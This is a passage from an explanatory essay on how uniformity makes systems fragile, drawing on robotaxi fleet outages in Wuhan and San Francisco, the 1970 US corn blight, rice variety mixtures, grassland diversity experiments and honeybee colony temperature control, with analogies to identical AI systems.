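Baidu's robotaxi service, Apollo Go, failed more abruptly. Police in Wuhan began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m. that its cars were blocking roads, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). In a video cited in Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026), a traffic officer said at least 100 cars had stopped. Baidu had hundreds of robotaxis in the city, so the fault may not have stopped all of them.

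The police reported no injuries. But Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, reported for Jiemian News that some cars had stopped in fast traffic and that videos showed other vehicles hitting them from behind. One passenger, Lu, sat for nearly two hours in a car on an elevated ring road. The doors could be opened, but trucks were passing on both sides. In City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers*, Lu says the emergency line kept hanging up and a promised specialist hadn't come after almost an hour. Traffic police eventually arrived with an Apollo Go driver.

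The cause is still not officially known. Police reported a "system failure", and a recorded message in Lu's car mentioned a "network issue". Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Jiemian that because so many cars stopped together, a break in communication with the company's central system was more likely than a failure of the driving software. By July, *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a look back after a hundred days by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, stated as fact that the cars had lost their link to the cloud, which triggered a rule to stop where they were.

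That is the most plausible explanation, but Baidu has not confirmed it. A Wuhan transport official promised on 2 April to publish the findings. Five months later, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), Baidu had still not disclosed what went wrong or what it had changed.

China's regulators responded by restricting the whole industry. In April they stopped issuing new permits for driverless vehicles, so no company could add robotaxis, start a test project or enter another city, according to The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026). Services already running elsewhere continued. A nationwide safety review ended in late June, and regulators gradually resumed issuing permits in some cities, according to The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026).

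Robotaxi service returned more slowly in Wuhan. From August, some people in outlying districts could hail a car again. In late November, 虎嗅网's *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？* (2026) quoted local officials as saying that Baidu was testing cars on the road in one district before a phased return to commercial service.

### Identical cars and a shared service

Similar behaviour and dependence on one central service are separate problems, and a fleet can have either without the other. If five robotaxi companies with completely different software all hired the same call centre, their cars would behave differently, but a blackout could still overwhelm the centre. A thousand identical cars that never contacted a call centre would not get stuck waiting for a reply, but they would all share any flaw in their driving.

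In San Francisco, most of the harm came from the shared service. The cars crossed dark junctions thousands of times. Philip Koopman, a specialist in the safety of automated vehicles, told Fortune (2025) that the incident looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars, and that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the cars began having trouble.

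Mixing different kinds of car would not have shortened the queue much, because its length depends on the total number of requests. If half the cars send a request at every dark signal and the other half never do, the desk gets as many requests as it would from identical cars that send a request at half of them. Fewer requests or more staff would have shortened the queue whether or not the cars varied.

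Uniform behaviour still affected how bad things got. Every Waymo that was waiting for an answer stayed where it was, even in a junction, and if the usual account of Wuhan is right, every Baidu car that lost its connection stopped in its lane. If half the cars had pulled over instead, half as many would have blocked the road. But a good rule in every car would have protected the road better than a mixture of good and bad rules, as was also true of cruise control.

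Using robotaxis from separate companies would give some protection against a failure like the one in Wuhan, as a mixed bus fleet does against a defect in one model, provided the companies didn't all use the same mobile network. It would help less in a blackout, because every company's cars would face the same dark traffic lights.

### What human drivers did

Human drivers also had trouble in the San Francisco blackout. The Voice of San Francisco reports that Mary Ellen Carroll, the city's head of emergency management, told a hearing that the streets went into gridlock just as the city went dark. Her quoted remarks don't make clear how much of the gridlock human drivers caused. Police had to direct traffic at major junctions, and the city advised people to stay at home. According to SFist (2025), Waymo first said that its cars had become too cautious amid the chaos of other drivers, though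 the company had an obvious interest in saying so.

The city's 42 incidents cover only automated vehicles, and nobody seems to have counted how often human drivers at the same junctions blocked a fire engine or drove into somebody at a dark traffic light. We therefore can't tell from this case whether a city full of human taxi drivers would have been better off overall.

Human drivers seem to have had the advantage of responding quickly. At a junction where the traffic lights are out, each driver decides alone, sometimes badly, but the decision takes seconds and doesn't get slower when thousands of others are deciding too. A driver blocking an ambulance can also respond to a shout. When a robotaxi is in the way, San Francisco's fire crews try hand signals, then speak to the company through the car's external microphone, and may end up moving the car themselves.

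Human drivers were protected against all stopping together mostly because they made decisions separately, which is easy to mistake for a benefit of people being different. Even if all the taxi drivers in San Francisco had been equally cautious and had the same habits, each would still have had their own judgement to use and no queue to wait in.

### What the fixes change

Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dead signals, so that staff can react earlier. It can also mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there can attribute dark lights to the outage and send fewer requests. If this cut the requests in the queue example by nine tenths, the number of staff needed would fall from 160 to 16. However, all cars in the area share the marking, so an error in it could give them all wrong information.

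Both measures deal with dark traffic lights, but the next two stoppages in San Francisco had other causes. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports that dozens of Waymos got stuck in heavy traffic in the Presidio, a large park, after the fireworks on 4 July 2026. Some ran out of power and needed towing, but nobody was hurt. The mayor took the matter up with the state, according to Barmann (2026) in *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle*. Campbell (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* that Waymo paused its service in the city again in November, when several cars couldn't get through flooded streets during a storm and caused traffic jams.

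Rules about staffing cover a wider range of causes. Since 1 July 2026, a Californian law, AB 1777, has required robotaxi companies to run a phone line on which emergency crews can reach a person within 30 seconds. San Francisco's agencies want the state to also require emergency plans that grow with the fleet, joint exercises, and data on where cars stop and for how long. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Senator Ed Markey has asked the federal road safety regulator to investigate remote assistance.

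*Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), a tracker of Chinese rules, lists Shanghai's requirements for test and demonstration vehicles, in force since 30 October. A company must have one remote safety officer per car, or one for every three cars with special approval, and must send someone to an immobilised driverless car within 15 minutes. At one officer for every three cars, the 800 cars in the queue example would have 267 officers, more than the 160 they need. Such a rule replaces a margin that depended on luck with one that an inspector can check, but it takes away much of the saving from removing the driver.

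Extra staff can't help if the connection fails, as it probably did in Wuhan. The car then needs to be able to stop safely on its own. Zhu argues that the Baidu cars should have pulled over to the roadside, and Smith has spent four years pushing for a minimum requirement for a safe stop that halting in a live lane wouldn't meet. China's first mandatory standard for highly automated cars takes effect in July 2027. Its final draft requires a car to handle a lost connection or failed remote help with its own systems.

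A pull-over rule is useful because it limits the damage even from faults that nobody has foreseen. But it can't always work, because an elevated road may have no hard shoulder, and if several hundred cars lose their connection at the same moment, they will all start looking for a place to stop.

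## Corn blight and crop mixtures

Waymo knew that all its cars depended on one team of remote workers, but American farmers in 1970 had less chance of seeing what their cornfields had in common. They grew many hybrids under many brand names, but nearly all shared one component inside their cells. A fungus that attacked that component spread through much of the country's corn (maize) in a single summer.

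### One component in almost every field

Corn has male flowers in the tassel at the top of the stalk and female flowers in the ears lower down, so a plant can pollinate itself. Hybrid seed companies have to prevent this, because the seed must come from a cross between two different *inbred lines*, strains whose plants are nearly identical. They usually planted two lines side by side and pulled the tassels off every plant in one of them, which took a lot of labour.

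In the 1940s breeders discovered corn with *Texas male-sterile cytoplasm*, or T cytoplasm, which produces no working pollen. Cytoplasm is everything in a cell outside the nucleus, including the mitochondria, which carry a few genes of their own, inherited only from the mother plant. Seed companies bred T cytoplasm into the mother line so they no longer had to remove its tassels. The father line usually carried a gene that restored fertility, so the farmer's crop still produced grain. Other types of cytoplasm also cause sterility, but the T type became popular because its sterility didn't break down in hot weather, according to Shike's *When the Corn Died*. Bauer's *The Corn Blight Problem* estimates that 85–90% of the corn grown in the US in 1970 contained T cytoplasm.

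The hybrids still differed in their nuclear genes, which control most of a plant's traits. In the spring of 1970, Art Hooker, a plant scientist at the University of Illinois, wrote that the many inbred lines gave the hybrids genetic variety, but that the cytoplasm of the American crop was "essentially uniform".

The varied nuclear genes offered little protection against the fungus's toxin. In a doctoral thesis, *Interactions of Corn Tissues with Helminthosporium Blight Fungi*, Comstock tested how well corn seedlings tolerated it. Seedlings with T cytoplasm were at least 80 times more sensitive than those with normal cytoplasm. Comstock found no difference among 17 lines with T cytoplasm, so a farmer who planted all 17 would still have had a crop with the same weakness throughout.

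Comstock also found no difference in response to the toxin among 45 lines with normal cytoplasm. This complicates the idea of a lost safety margin, because it suggests that the national crop was about as uniform before T cytoplasm arrived, but resistant. Seed companies then switched to a nearly uniform crop that happened to be susceptible. Variety would still have been insurance, since nobody knew in advance which cytoplasm would prove vulnerable. If half the fields had kept the normal type, the fungus would have had far less to attack.

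### The summer of 1970

Southern corn leaf blight had been a minor disease in the US. It makes tan spots on the leaves, and in warm, damp weather these spots can merge and kill a susceptible plant within 10 to 14 days. In 1969 unusually bad cases appeared in scattered fields in Illinois, Indiana and Iowa. The cause was a new variant of the fungus, race T, whose toxin acted on T cytoplasm. Hooker noticed the symptoms that autumn, but by then the companies had already harvested the seed for 1970.

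Race T spread through Florida and other south-eastern states between late February and June. Winds carried its spores north, and by late August it had reached Minnesota, Michigan and Ontario. The official forecast in July was 83.1 bushels an acre, but the December estimate of the harvest was 71.7, 14% lower. Total production fell about 700 million bushels short of the forecast 4.8 billion. Bauer attributes these losses to blight combined with severe drought in some areas. Bruns (2017), in *Southern Corn Leaf Blight*, puts the loss from blight at 15% of the crop, worth $1 billion at the time.

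Terry Williams, then a new research scientist at the seed company Pioneer, gave his father enough seed of a hybrid without T cytoplasm to plant 15 acres in Indiana. The crop looked so much healthier than the surrounding corn that farmers drove there to find out why. The comparison is rough because the hybrid may have differed from the surrounding corn in other ways, but both grew in the same region in the same summer.

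### A mistake or bad luck

The older account treats the epidemic as the result of a serious error. In 1972 a committee of the US National Research Council, which advises the government on science, published *Genetic Vulnerability of Major Crops*. According to the Council's *Managing Global Genetic Resources* (1993), the committee warned that modern breeding may have contributed to the crisis and recommended widening the genetic base of the major crops. Bruns likewise concludes that the seed industry should never again make a crop so uniform.

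Some critics blamed the companies more directly. *Hybrid Seeds in History and Historiography* quotes Mooney's 1979 argument that brand names had "disguised the fundamental genetic uniformity" of corporate seed, so farmers took the same risk without knowing it.

In *Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemic*, Balint-Kurti and Pataky (2024) dispute the blame for the epidemic, which they describe as an unlucky consequence of a useful technology. They put the loss at about 16% of the crop, or $8 billion in today's money, but emphasise that the epidemic lasted only one season because of quick and careful publicly funded research.

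The biology partly supports them. One gene in T cytoplasm caused both sterile pollen and sensitivity to a toxin, and breeders who selected for the sterility couldn't see the sensitivity until a fungus that made the toxin appeared. The National Research Council's 1993 report itself calls this kind of case "highly unpredictable".

There had been warnings, though. Researchers had found the new race in the Philippines in 1961. In Wisconsin, a different fungus began to damage cornfields in 1967 and 1968. UW–Madison Plant Pathology's *Texas male-sterile cytoplasm Corn* (2025) gives the recollections of Gayle Worf, who investigated the damage with Deane Arny. They planted pairs of inbred lines that were genetically identical except for their cytoplasm, and only the plants with T cytoplasm were susceptible. In the autumn of 1968, Worf suggested to a meeting of seed producers that they return to normal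 cytoplasm for vulnerable sites. The main distributor of inbred seed objected angrily.

Two different fungi had therefore exploited T cytoplasm within a few years, which makes the epidemic look less like an accident. Oats had suffered a similar epidemic in the 1940s, after breeders introduced a gene that also made the plants sensitive to a fungal toxin. *Comparative Genome Structure, Secondary Metabolite, and Effector Coding Capacity across Cochliobolus Pathogens* notes that both epidemics broke out less than 30 years after breeders introduced the gene responsible. The breeders who adopted T cytoplasm have a strong claim to bad luck, but an industry that still used it for most of its seed in 1970 has a much weaker one.

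Luck also helped keep the epidemic short. In 1971 there was enough resistant or partly resistant seed for only about half the crop, and the fungus had survived the winter in the Corn Belt. Bauer, who followed the disease through the season, concludes that it stayed mild mainly because of the weather. Farmers planted early in a warm, dry spring, and cool, dry weather from mid-July to mid-August held the fungus back. In late August only about 5% of the corn in the monitored area was severely infected, and the national yield was the highest on record. By the 1972 planting season seed companies had replaced T cytoplasm, which ended the threat from race T for good.

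The 1970 epidemic is hard to spot in national corn yields, and some people think its reputation is exaggerated. *Blight is right* (2012), a post on the crop diversity blog agro.biodiver.se, describes a reader who once showed an audience about 70 years of US corn yields without the dates and asked them to pick out 1970. Nobody could. On a chart that removes the long upward trend, 1970 is visible, but the drought of 1988 and the floods of 1993 look worse. However, a national average hides ruined fields by combining them with areas the disease hardly reached. Williams recalled yields of 10 to 15 bushels an acre in the worst places.

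The crop was vulnerable, whoever was to blame. Pataky, one of the two scientists who defend the breeders, had earlier told Shike that the epidemic taught the industry that "without diversity, we are vulnerable". But in a survey by Duvick (1984), in *Genetic Diversity in Major Farm Crops on the Farm and in Reserve*, only 5% of corn breeders called genetic vulnerability a serious problem in their crop, while 64% said it wasn't serious. They were judging their own work, but US corn yields had risen by an average of 3% a year for 50 years, which supported their view.

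### Mixed rice in Yunnan

We can't tell from the 1970 epidemic how much a more varied crop would have lost, because no comparable crop with mixed cytoplasm grew alongside it. Zhu and colleagues (2000), in *Genetic diversity and disease control in rice*, made that kind of comparison in Yunnan, south-west China. They studied rice blast, a fungal disease and the most important one in rice.

Farmers planted mixtures of rice varieties in every rice field of five townships in 1998 and ten townships in 1999. Researchers kept control plots with a single variety. The mixtures combined tall glutinous (sticky) rice, which is susceptible to blast, with resistant hybrid rice. Blast on the susceptible varieties was 94% less severe in the mixtures than in the single-variety plots, and those varieties yielded 89% more. By the end of the two years, the farmers had stopped spraying fungicide.

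The experiment's large scale makes it unusually convincing, because spores travel between fields and a small trial plot would catch many from its neighbours. The scale could also have made the results understate the benefit. The control plots stood among fields producing fewer spores than usual, so they may have had less disease than they would have in a district planted entirely with susceptible rice.

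The 89% figure applies only to the susceptible varieties. Suppose they normally provide one tonne of a ten-tonne harvest and resistant rice provides the rest. An 89% gain on that one tonne adds 0.89 tonnes, or about 9%, to the total.

Mixing rice varieties had benefits besides reducing disease. The tall glutinous plants may have caught more light when they stood among shorter ones, according to a summary by the farming network ECHOcommunity. When farmers in Sichuan province tried the method on more than 3,000 hectares in 2001, drought kept blast low even in susceptible rice. The mixtures still produced 0.5 to 1.0 tonnes a hectare more than hybrid rice alone, according to Rice Today. After a rainstorm, glutinous rice grown alone fell over, but it stayed upright in the mixtures.

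### Results elsewhere

The Yunnan result is at the favourable end of the evidence. Reiss and Drinkwater (2018), in *Cultivar mixtures*, combined 91 studies with over 3,600 observations and found that mixtures yielded 2.2% more than their component varieties grown separately. Mixtures did better when they contained more varieties or when the varieties differed more from each other. In pooled trials, mixing raises yields by about 16% in rice and 8.5% in maize, but by less than 1% in barley and not at all in sorghum.

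*Mix and manage* tested seven mixtures of three wheat varieties over three years in Bangladesh against wheat blast, a close relative of the rice disease. Without fungicide, the effect of mixing on yield ranged from a 27% gain to a 24% loss, with an average gain of 2%. Both extremes came from the same two varieties, but the loss came two years later and with the proportions reversed. A farmer who picked a mixture at random because of the Yunnan results could easily have been disappointed. Some of the combinations Zhu's team tried also failed to control blast.

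Crop mixtures may steady harvests more dependably than they increase them. *Increased yield stability of field-grown winter barley (Hordeum vulgare L.) varietal mixtures* reports a barley trial in which mixtures and single varieties had the same average yield. The mixtures yielded more consistently, even though both of them contained a variety with very erratic yields. For *Cultivar mixtures increase stability and productivity over time through asynchrony and complementarity*, Su, Zhang and Zhao (2025) grew maize for seven years in Gansu, north-west China. Their mixtures yielded more grain, with less variation from year to year, partly because the varieties had good and bad years at different times. Ecologists report a similar effect in communities with many species.

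### Why mixing slows an epidemic

An infected plant releases spores, and the epidemic grows only if enough of them land on plants that can catch the disease. Suppose that, in a large field of susceptible plants, each infected plant infects three more in every cycle. One initial infection then leads to 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, new infections in the tenth cycle. If half the plants are resistant and the two kinds are well mixed, about half the spores land on resistant plants. Each infected plant then infects only 1.5 others, and the tenth cycle produces about 58 new infections. If only one plant in four is susceptible, each infection leads to 0.75 new ones, and the disease dies out.

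Halving the number of targets cuts the disease a thousandfold by the tenth cycle in this example, because the reduction repeats in every cycle. The advantage is much smaller when nearly all plants are susceptible. At the 85% share of T cytoplasm in 1970, each infection would lead to 2.55 others, and the tenth cycle would still produce about 11,600. These numbers illustrate the mechanism but don't predict the size of an outbreak, because real epidemics eventually run out of healthy plants and, in 1970, whole fields were either susceptible or resistant.

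*Understanding the effect of component proportions on disease control* reports that in general models of crop mixtures, disease spreads more slowly mostly because there are fewer susceptible plants in a given area, which also puts more distance between them. In the study's trials of a leaf disease, even mixtures with very unequal proportions gave a large part of the benefit.

Resistant plants can also physically block spores. *Crop Diversification to Control Rust in Faba Bean Caused by Uromyces viciae-fabae* found that a tall faba bean variety resistant to rust, a fungal disease, shielded a shorter susceptible one. This *barrier effect* depends on the shape of the plants as well as their resistance.

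Neighbours can also change how susceptible a plant is to disease. *Plant neighbour-modulated susceptibility to pathogens in intraspecific mixtures* tested one wheat and one rice variety beside nine different neighbours each, infecting the plants under conditions in which the disease could not spread between them. One neighbour reduced leaf damage in wheat by 30%, and two reduced it in rice, by 32% and 27%. Most neighbours gave no significant protection, which may be one reason why results vary so much between mixtures.

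### What mixtures cost

The average gain of 2.2% is relative to the average yield of a mixture's components, but a farmer could plant only the best one. If two varieties yield 9 and 7 tonnes a hectare alone, their average is 8, and a mixture that does 2.2% better yields about 8.2. The farmer gives up 0.8 tonnes a hectare if the first variety does as well as expected. The mixture is worth planting when the farmer doesn't know which variety will do best, or when disease might ruin one of them.

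Handling is often the bigger obstacle. Farmers in Yunnan harvested by hand, so they could easily keep the glutinous and hybrid grains apart. A combine harvester cuts everything at once, so the varieties have to ripen together and the buyer has to accept mixed grain. Angus Gowthorpe, a British farmer featured in the Farmers Weekly article *Can wheat blends raise yields and cut disease control costs?*, chose four wheats for a blend by balancing disease resistance, ripening dates, grain weight and yield. The previous blend had lasted three seasons, until one of its varieties began to lose its resistance on other farms.

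Breeders also have good reason to rely on a few successful lines. The National Research Council's 1993 report attributes about half of the yield gains in four major US crops to better varieties, and finds that modern hybrids outperform old ones in both good and bad conditions, except in extreme environments. Six inbred lines went into the hybrids on at least 71% of US corn land in 1969. Using more lines would have meant using some that performed worse. That costs each farmer money every year, but the protection helps only in the rare year when it's needed. Firms that choose among AI models for trading face a similar incentive.

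### Where plants stop being a good comparison

The most useful lesson for people and software is that things that look different can all be vulnerable to the same threat if they share a component. Counting corn hybrids or seed brands in 1970 would have overstated the crop's diversity, just as counting AI products that all run on one LLM would overstate theirs. Researchers who study hiring software call a version of this problem *algorithmic monoculture*.

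Natural variety does not guarantee safety either. American chestnut trees differed genetically, yet an imported fungus destroyed almost the whole species, because nearly all the trees shared the weakness it exploited. The National Research Council calls such cases unusual, but this one is a reason not to assume that people are protected just because they differ.

The comparison weakens because a fungus evolves. Planting one crop variety widely gives any strain that can infect it more plants to infect, so that strain becomes more common. Race T probably did not have to evolve its toxin from scratch. In *Clues to an Evolutionary Mystery*, Condon, Elliott and colleagues (2018) found the toxin genes in ancestral species, which suggests that the genes are ancient. Millions of acres of corn with T cytoplasm gave a fungus with those genes a large advantage.

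Computer attackers behave somewhat like this, since a flaw in a widely used program is worth more effort than one in a program that few people use. Many other shocks do not adapt. Uniformity can make these shocks more damaging, but not more likely. For example, the similarity of Waymo's cars did not raise the chance of the fire that darkened San Francisco's traffic lights. Using the frequency of crop epidemics to estimate the risk from identical AI systems will therefore overstate that risk where the danger comes from weather, accidents or ordinary bad news.

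Variety within a crop seems to help least against bad weather. The site agro.biodiver.se argues that in industrial agriculture, genetic diversity protects well against unpredictable pests and diseases but probably does little against drought or flood. The steadier yields in Gansu suggest that this view is too pessimistic, though a severe drought can still harm every variety in a field.

Another difference is that a resistant plant stays resistant when its neighbours fall ill, at least within a season. Traders and AI agents can change their behaviour to match those around them, as Gemini 3 Flash did when it traded alongside trend-followers. A mixture of people or models may lose its resistant members just when they are needed, and the calculation with the infected plants would then greatly overestimate the protection from variety.

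Recovery may also be harder outside farming. Seed companies could abandon T cytoplasm quickly because they still had lines with normal cytoplasm and could go back to removing tassels by hand. A company that has replaced everyone who could do a job would have to hire and train people before it could go back to its old method.

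## Grassland plots and honeybee colonies

Mixed plant populations can grow more steadily even when there is no disease to slow, because a year that is bad for one species may suit another. In 1999 the ecologists Shigeo Yachi and Michel Loreau turned this idea into a mathematical model, the *insurance hypothesis*. *Role of functionally dominant species in varying environmental regimes* explains that the model predicts two benefits. Total growth varies less from year to year (the *buffering effect*), and average growth rises because the species that suits the current conditions takes over (the *performance-enhancing effect*).

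Suppose half the years on a plot are wet and half are dry. Grass A produces 100 grams per square metre in a wet year and 20 in a dry one, while grass B produces 40 and 80. Ecologists often measure stability as average yearly growth divided by its standard deviation, so a higher number means steadier growth.

| What grows on the plot | Wet year | Dry year | Average | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
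| Grass A alone | 100 | 20 | 60 | 1.5 |
| Grass B alone | 40 | 80 | 60 | 3 |
| Half the plot each | 70 | 50 | 60 | 6 |
| Each grass spreads to 80% of the plot in its good years | 88 | 68 | 78 | 7.8 |

The third row shows buffering alone, and the fourth shows both effects. In the fourth row, each grass fluctuates far more than the total does. A falls from 80 grams in a wet year to 4 in a dry one, while B rises from 8 to 64. A's stability is 1.1 and B's is 1.3, both lower than when each grew alone.

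*Combining field experiments and predictive models* points out that insurance requires response diversity, so two species are not enough if they respond alike. If the second grass also grew better in wet years, producing 90 grams in a wet year and 30 in a dry one, an equal mixture would produce 95 and 25. Its stability would be 1.7, hardly better than that of A alone.

### An old argument in ecology

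The ecologist Charles Elton proposed in 1958 that more diverse communities are more stable. In the early 1970s Robert May showed mathematically that, in standard models, adding competing species makes a community less stable. A 1975 review of more than 200 papers found that most of the evidence did not support Elton.

May had also suggested a possible solution in the afterthoughts to his book. An ecosystem's total growth might be steadier with more species even though each species was less steady, as in the example with two grasses. Ecologists generally overlooked this idea for two decades, according to *Biodiversity and Ecosystem Functioning* (Tilman, Isbell and Cowles, 2014).

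### The Minnesota plots

The evidence that revived the idea came from Cedar Creek, a research reserve in Minnesota. David Tilman and John Downing were following 207 grassland plots there when the worst drought in 50 years struck in 1987–1988. In *Biodiversity and stability in grasslands* (1994), they reported that plots with more species before the drought kept more of their growth and recovered more fully.

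Tilman (1999), in *The Ecological Consequences of Changes in Biodiversity*, found that total growth also varied less from year to year in the more diverse plots between 1984 and 1997, even when he left out the drought. The result held after he adjusted for up to 20 other factors.

However, the differences in the number of species between plots were a side effect of the researchers adding nitrogen fertiliser at different rates. The ecologist Michael Huston objected that fertiliser also changes which species grow, and that this "hidden treatment" could explain the result. Tilman accepted that a study of this kind would always be open to other explanations.

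A second experiment dealt with that problem by controlling the species directly. For *Biodiversity and ecosystem stability in a decade-long grassland experiment* (2006), Tilman, Reich and Knops sowed 168 plots, each 9 metres square, with 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 species, drawn at random for each plot from a pool of 18 prairie perennials. They weeded the plots three or four times a year, and every August from 1996 to 2005 they cut, dried and weighed samples of the growth. Rainfall in the growing season varied more than twofold over the decade.

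The 16-species plots were about 70% more stable than the single-species plots. Individual species were less stable in the more diverse plots, as May had predicted mathematically. The 16-species plots also produced on average 180% more plant mass than the single-species plots in the last five years, a gain from mixing that ecologists call *overyielding*.

### A strong species, or plain averaging

A plot with many species is more likely to include an unusually productive one. In the second experiment, each species had a 1 in 18 chance of being in a single-species plot and a 16 in 18 chance of being in a 16-species plot. If one grass produced most of the growth, a farmer could sow that grass alone.

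If this *sampling effect* were the whole explanation, no mixture would outgrow the best single species. The experiment's early results looked consistent with that. But in 2011, 2012 and 2013, respectively, 34, 35 and 32 of the 35 plots with 16 species outgrew the best single-species plot, according to a 2014 review by Tilman and colleagues. Diverse plots did better partly because they had built up more nitrogen in the soil and had deeper roots. Huston and colleagues had also suggested that the gain depended on legumes, plants that add nitrogen to the soil, but two experiments without legumes still found that mixtures grew more.

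These replies are about how much the plots grew. The 70% figure for stability compares the mixtures with the average of the single-species plots, so it doesn't show that plots with 16 species were steadier than the steadiest species grown alone.

The other main objection was that the extra stability is only statistical averaging, which works even if the species never affect one another. Tilman calls this the *portfolio effect*, after the way investors spread their money. He derived a formula for N equally common species that share a fixed total mass and vary independently:

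stability of the mixture ÷ stability of one species alone = N^((z − 1)/2)

z describes how quickly a species' variance falls as the species becomes rarer. If z is 2, stability rises with the square root of N, as it does when independent people's estimates are averaged. If z is 1, splitting the plot between more species does not increase stability. Tilman measured a z of about 1.3 in the older plots, and the second experiment gave 1.6.

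For 16 species, the formula predicts that a mixture is 1.5 times as stable as a single species when z is 1.3 and 2.3 times as stable when z is 1.6. The measured ratio in the second experiment was about 1.7, even though overyielding should have raised it above 2.3. The formula probably overestimates stability because all the species in a plot faced the same weather and weren't equally common. In one unusually steady plot sown with 16 species, about seven species made up 90% of the growth.

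Tilman agreed with much of this objection. In the older plots, species tended to replace one another, but that reduced the total variance by only about a fifth, and in three of the four fields the effect grew weaker with more species. In the second experiment, there was no sign that replacement became stronger with diversity either. Averaging and overyielding explained its result, and the 2014 review attributes more of the effect to overyielding.

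The objection does little to weaken the case for a safety margin, because averaging is itself a form of protection. But the protection is less remarkable than the word "insurance" suggests, because most of the steadiness came without one species compensating for another.

### Where ecologists stand now

The 2014 review, whose lead author ran the Minnesota experiments, concludes that diversity increases total growth and makes it steadier. Across hundreds of studies, diverse mixtures were about twice as productive as single species. Evidence on stability is more limited because few experiments run long enough to measure it.

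*Environmental heterogeneity modulates the effect of plant diversity on the spatial variability* reports that earlier work had traced stability mainly to species responding to the environment at different times. This need not conflict with the Minnesota result, because species can have good years at different times without one's gain causing another's loss.

Results for short, severe shocks are less clear. When researchers imposed an eight-week drought on another set of plots, the share of growth lost didn't depend on the number of species. Over the previous four years, the plots with more species had been steadier, so Tilman and colleagues suggest that the benefit is reliable only over longer periods.

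*Linking biodiversity and ecosystems* notes that diversity has made populations of individual species less stable in some studies and more stable in others, including experiments on aquatic food webs.

### How a hive keeps its temperature

Honeybees are more like people at work than grasses are, because they regulate the temperature of their nest, while grasses do not regulate the total growth of a field. Thousands of worker bees do the same job without a manager, and they start responding at different levels of the same signal.

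Developing bees need a temperature between 32 and 36°C. According to *Honeybee Colony Thermoregulation*, pupae that spend too long below 32°C often have shrivelled wings and legs. Workers warm the nest by huddling and working their flight muscles, and cool it by fanning and evaporating water. Each worker starts fanning when the temperature passes her own threshold, which depends partly on her genes. A queen mates with about 12 males on average, so a colony consists of groups of workers, each with a different father.

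Suppose a colony has 1,000 bees that could fan, and on a warm day 200 of them are enough to stop the nest heating up. If every bee starts fanning at 36°C, all 1,000 start at once, five times as many as needed. Because the bees take a moment to react, the nest has cooled well below 36°C by the time they stop. It then warms until they all start again.

If the thresholds are spread evenly between 35 and 37°C, 100 bees are fanning at 35.2°C and 200 at 35.4°C, where the temperature settles. If the day gets hotter and the nest needs 600 fanners, the temperature rises to 36.2°C and settles there. Each small rise brings in a few more bees, so the number fanning matches the number needed.

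The spread has to be the right width, though. If the bees' thresholds ranged from 25 to 45°C, the same colony would settle at 29°C on the warm day and 37°C on the hot one, and either temperature could harm the brood. Spreading thresholds also works because fanning removes the heat that triggers it. In 1987, by contrast, portfolio insurers' sales lowered prices, which triggered more sales.

### One father or many

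Julia Jones and colleagues in Australia tested whether this happens in real hives (*Honey bee nest thermoregulation*, 2004). *Genetische diversiteit belangrijk voor stabiele temperatuur van broednest* (Jones, 2005), the Dutch version for beekeepers, describes three experiments.

The first experiment compared four colonies whose queens the researchers had inseminated with sperm from one male and four whose queens had mated naturally. The researchers gave both groups the same numbers of workers and amounts of brood, then recorded the temperature in the middle of each nest for four weeks. Both groups averaged 35°C, but the temperature ranged from 33.8 to 36.2°C in the single-father colonies and only from 34.6 to 35.4°C in the others.

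In the second experiment, the researchers raised the temperature around the hives to 40°C for an hour. The swings in the single-father colonies were then nearly four times as large as in the diverse ones.

In the third study, researchers looked for the mechanism. They inseminated two queens with sperm from five males each, warmed the surroundings of their hives from 25 to 40°C in steps of one degree, and collected fanning bees at the entrance every two degrees. They used DNA tests to identify each bee's father. In one colony, the daughters of two males hardly fanned, while those of two others were very active. In the other colony, fanning was more evenly spread, but the groups still differed.

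The evidence for the mechanism is convincing, but the evidence for the size of its effect is weaker. Eight colonies is a small sample, and the colonies in the first experiment differed in whether the queen was artificially inseminated or mated naturally, as well as in whether the workers had one father or many. Bees that weren't fanning at the entrance may have been cooling the nest from inside. Graham, Myerscough and Jones reproduced the same patterns in simulations with varied thresholds (*Modelling the role of intracolonial genetic diversity on regulation of brood temperature*), although they had also worked on the experiments.

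Even the single-father colonies kept their temperature almost entirely within the range that the brood needs. The average temperature alone showed no difference between the two groups.

More recent work also finds that bees differ in their responses to temperature, but not always for the reason Jones and colleagues assumed. *A slow–fast genotypic difference in metabolic rate shapes thermal responses in honeybees* found that bees with different versions of a single gene differ in how their metabolic rate changes with temperature. In an experiment reported in *The Weak Worker Hypothesis*, researchers blew 45°C air into two hives, and the bees that tolerated heat least well started fanning first. If this holds more widely, a breeder who selected only hardy workers might also remove the ones that start cooling the nest early.

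### Later tests of colony health

Other researchers have mostly tested whether more fathers make a colony healthier, without measuring its temperature. Heather Mattila and Thomas Seeley compared new colonies whose workers had 15 fathers with colonies whose workers had one, and concluded in *Genetic Diversity May Be the Key to New Honey Bee Colony Success* (2007) that diversity is critical to a new colony's productivity and long-term survival. Steadier temperatures could be part of the reason. But according to National Geographic's *Genetic diversity gives honeybees an edge*, a diverse workforce also responds more flexibly to new sources of food, so the benefit can't be credited to fanning alone.

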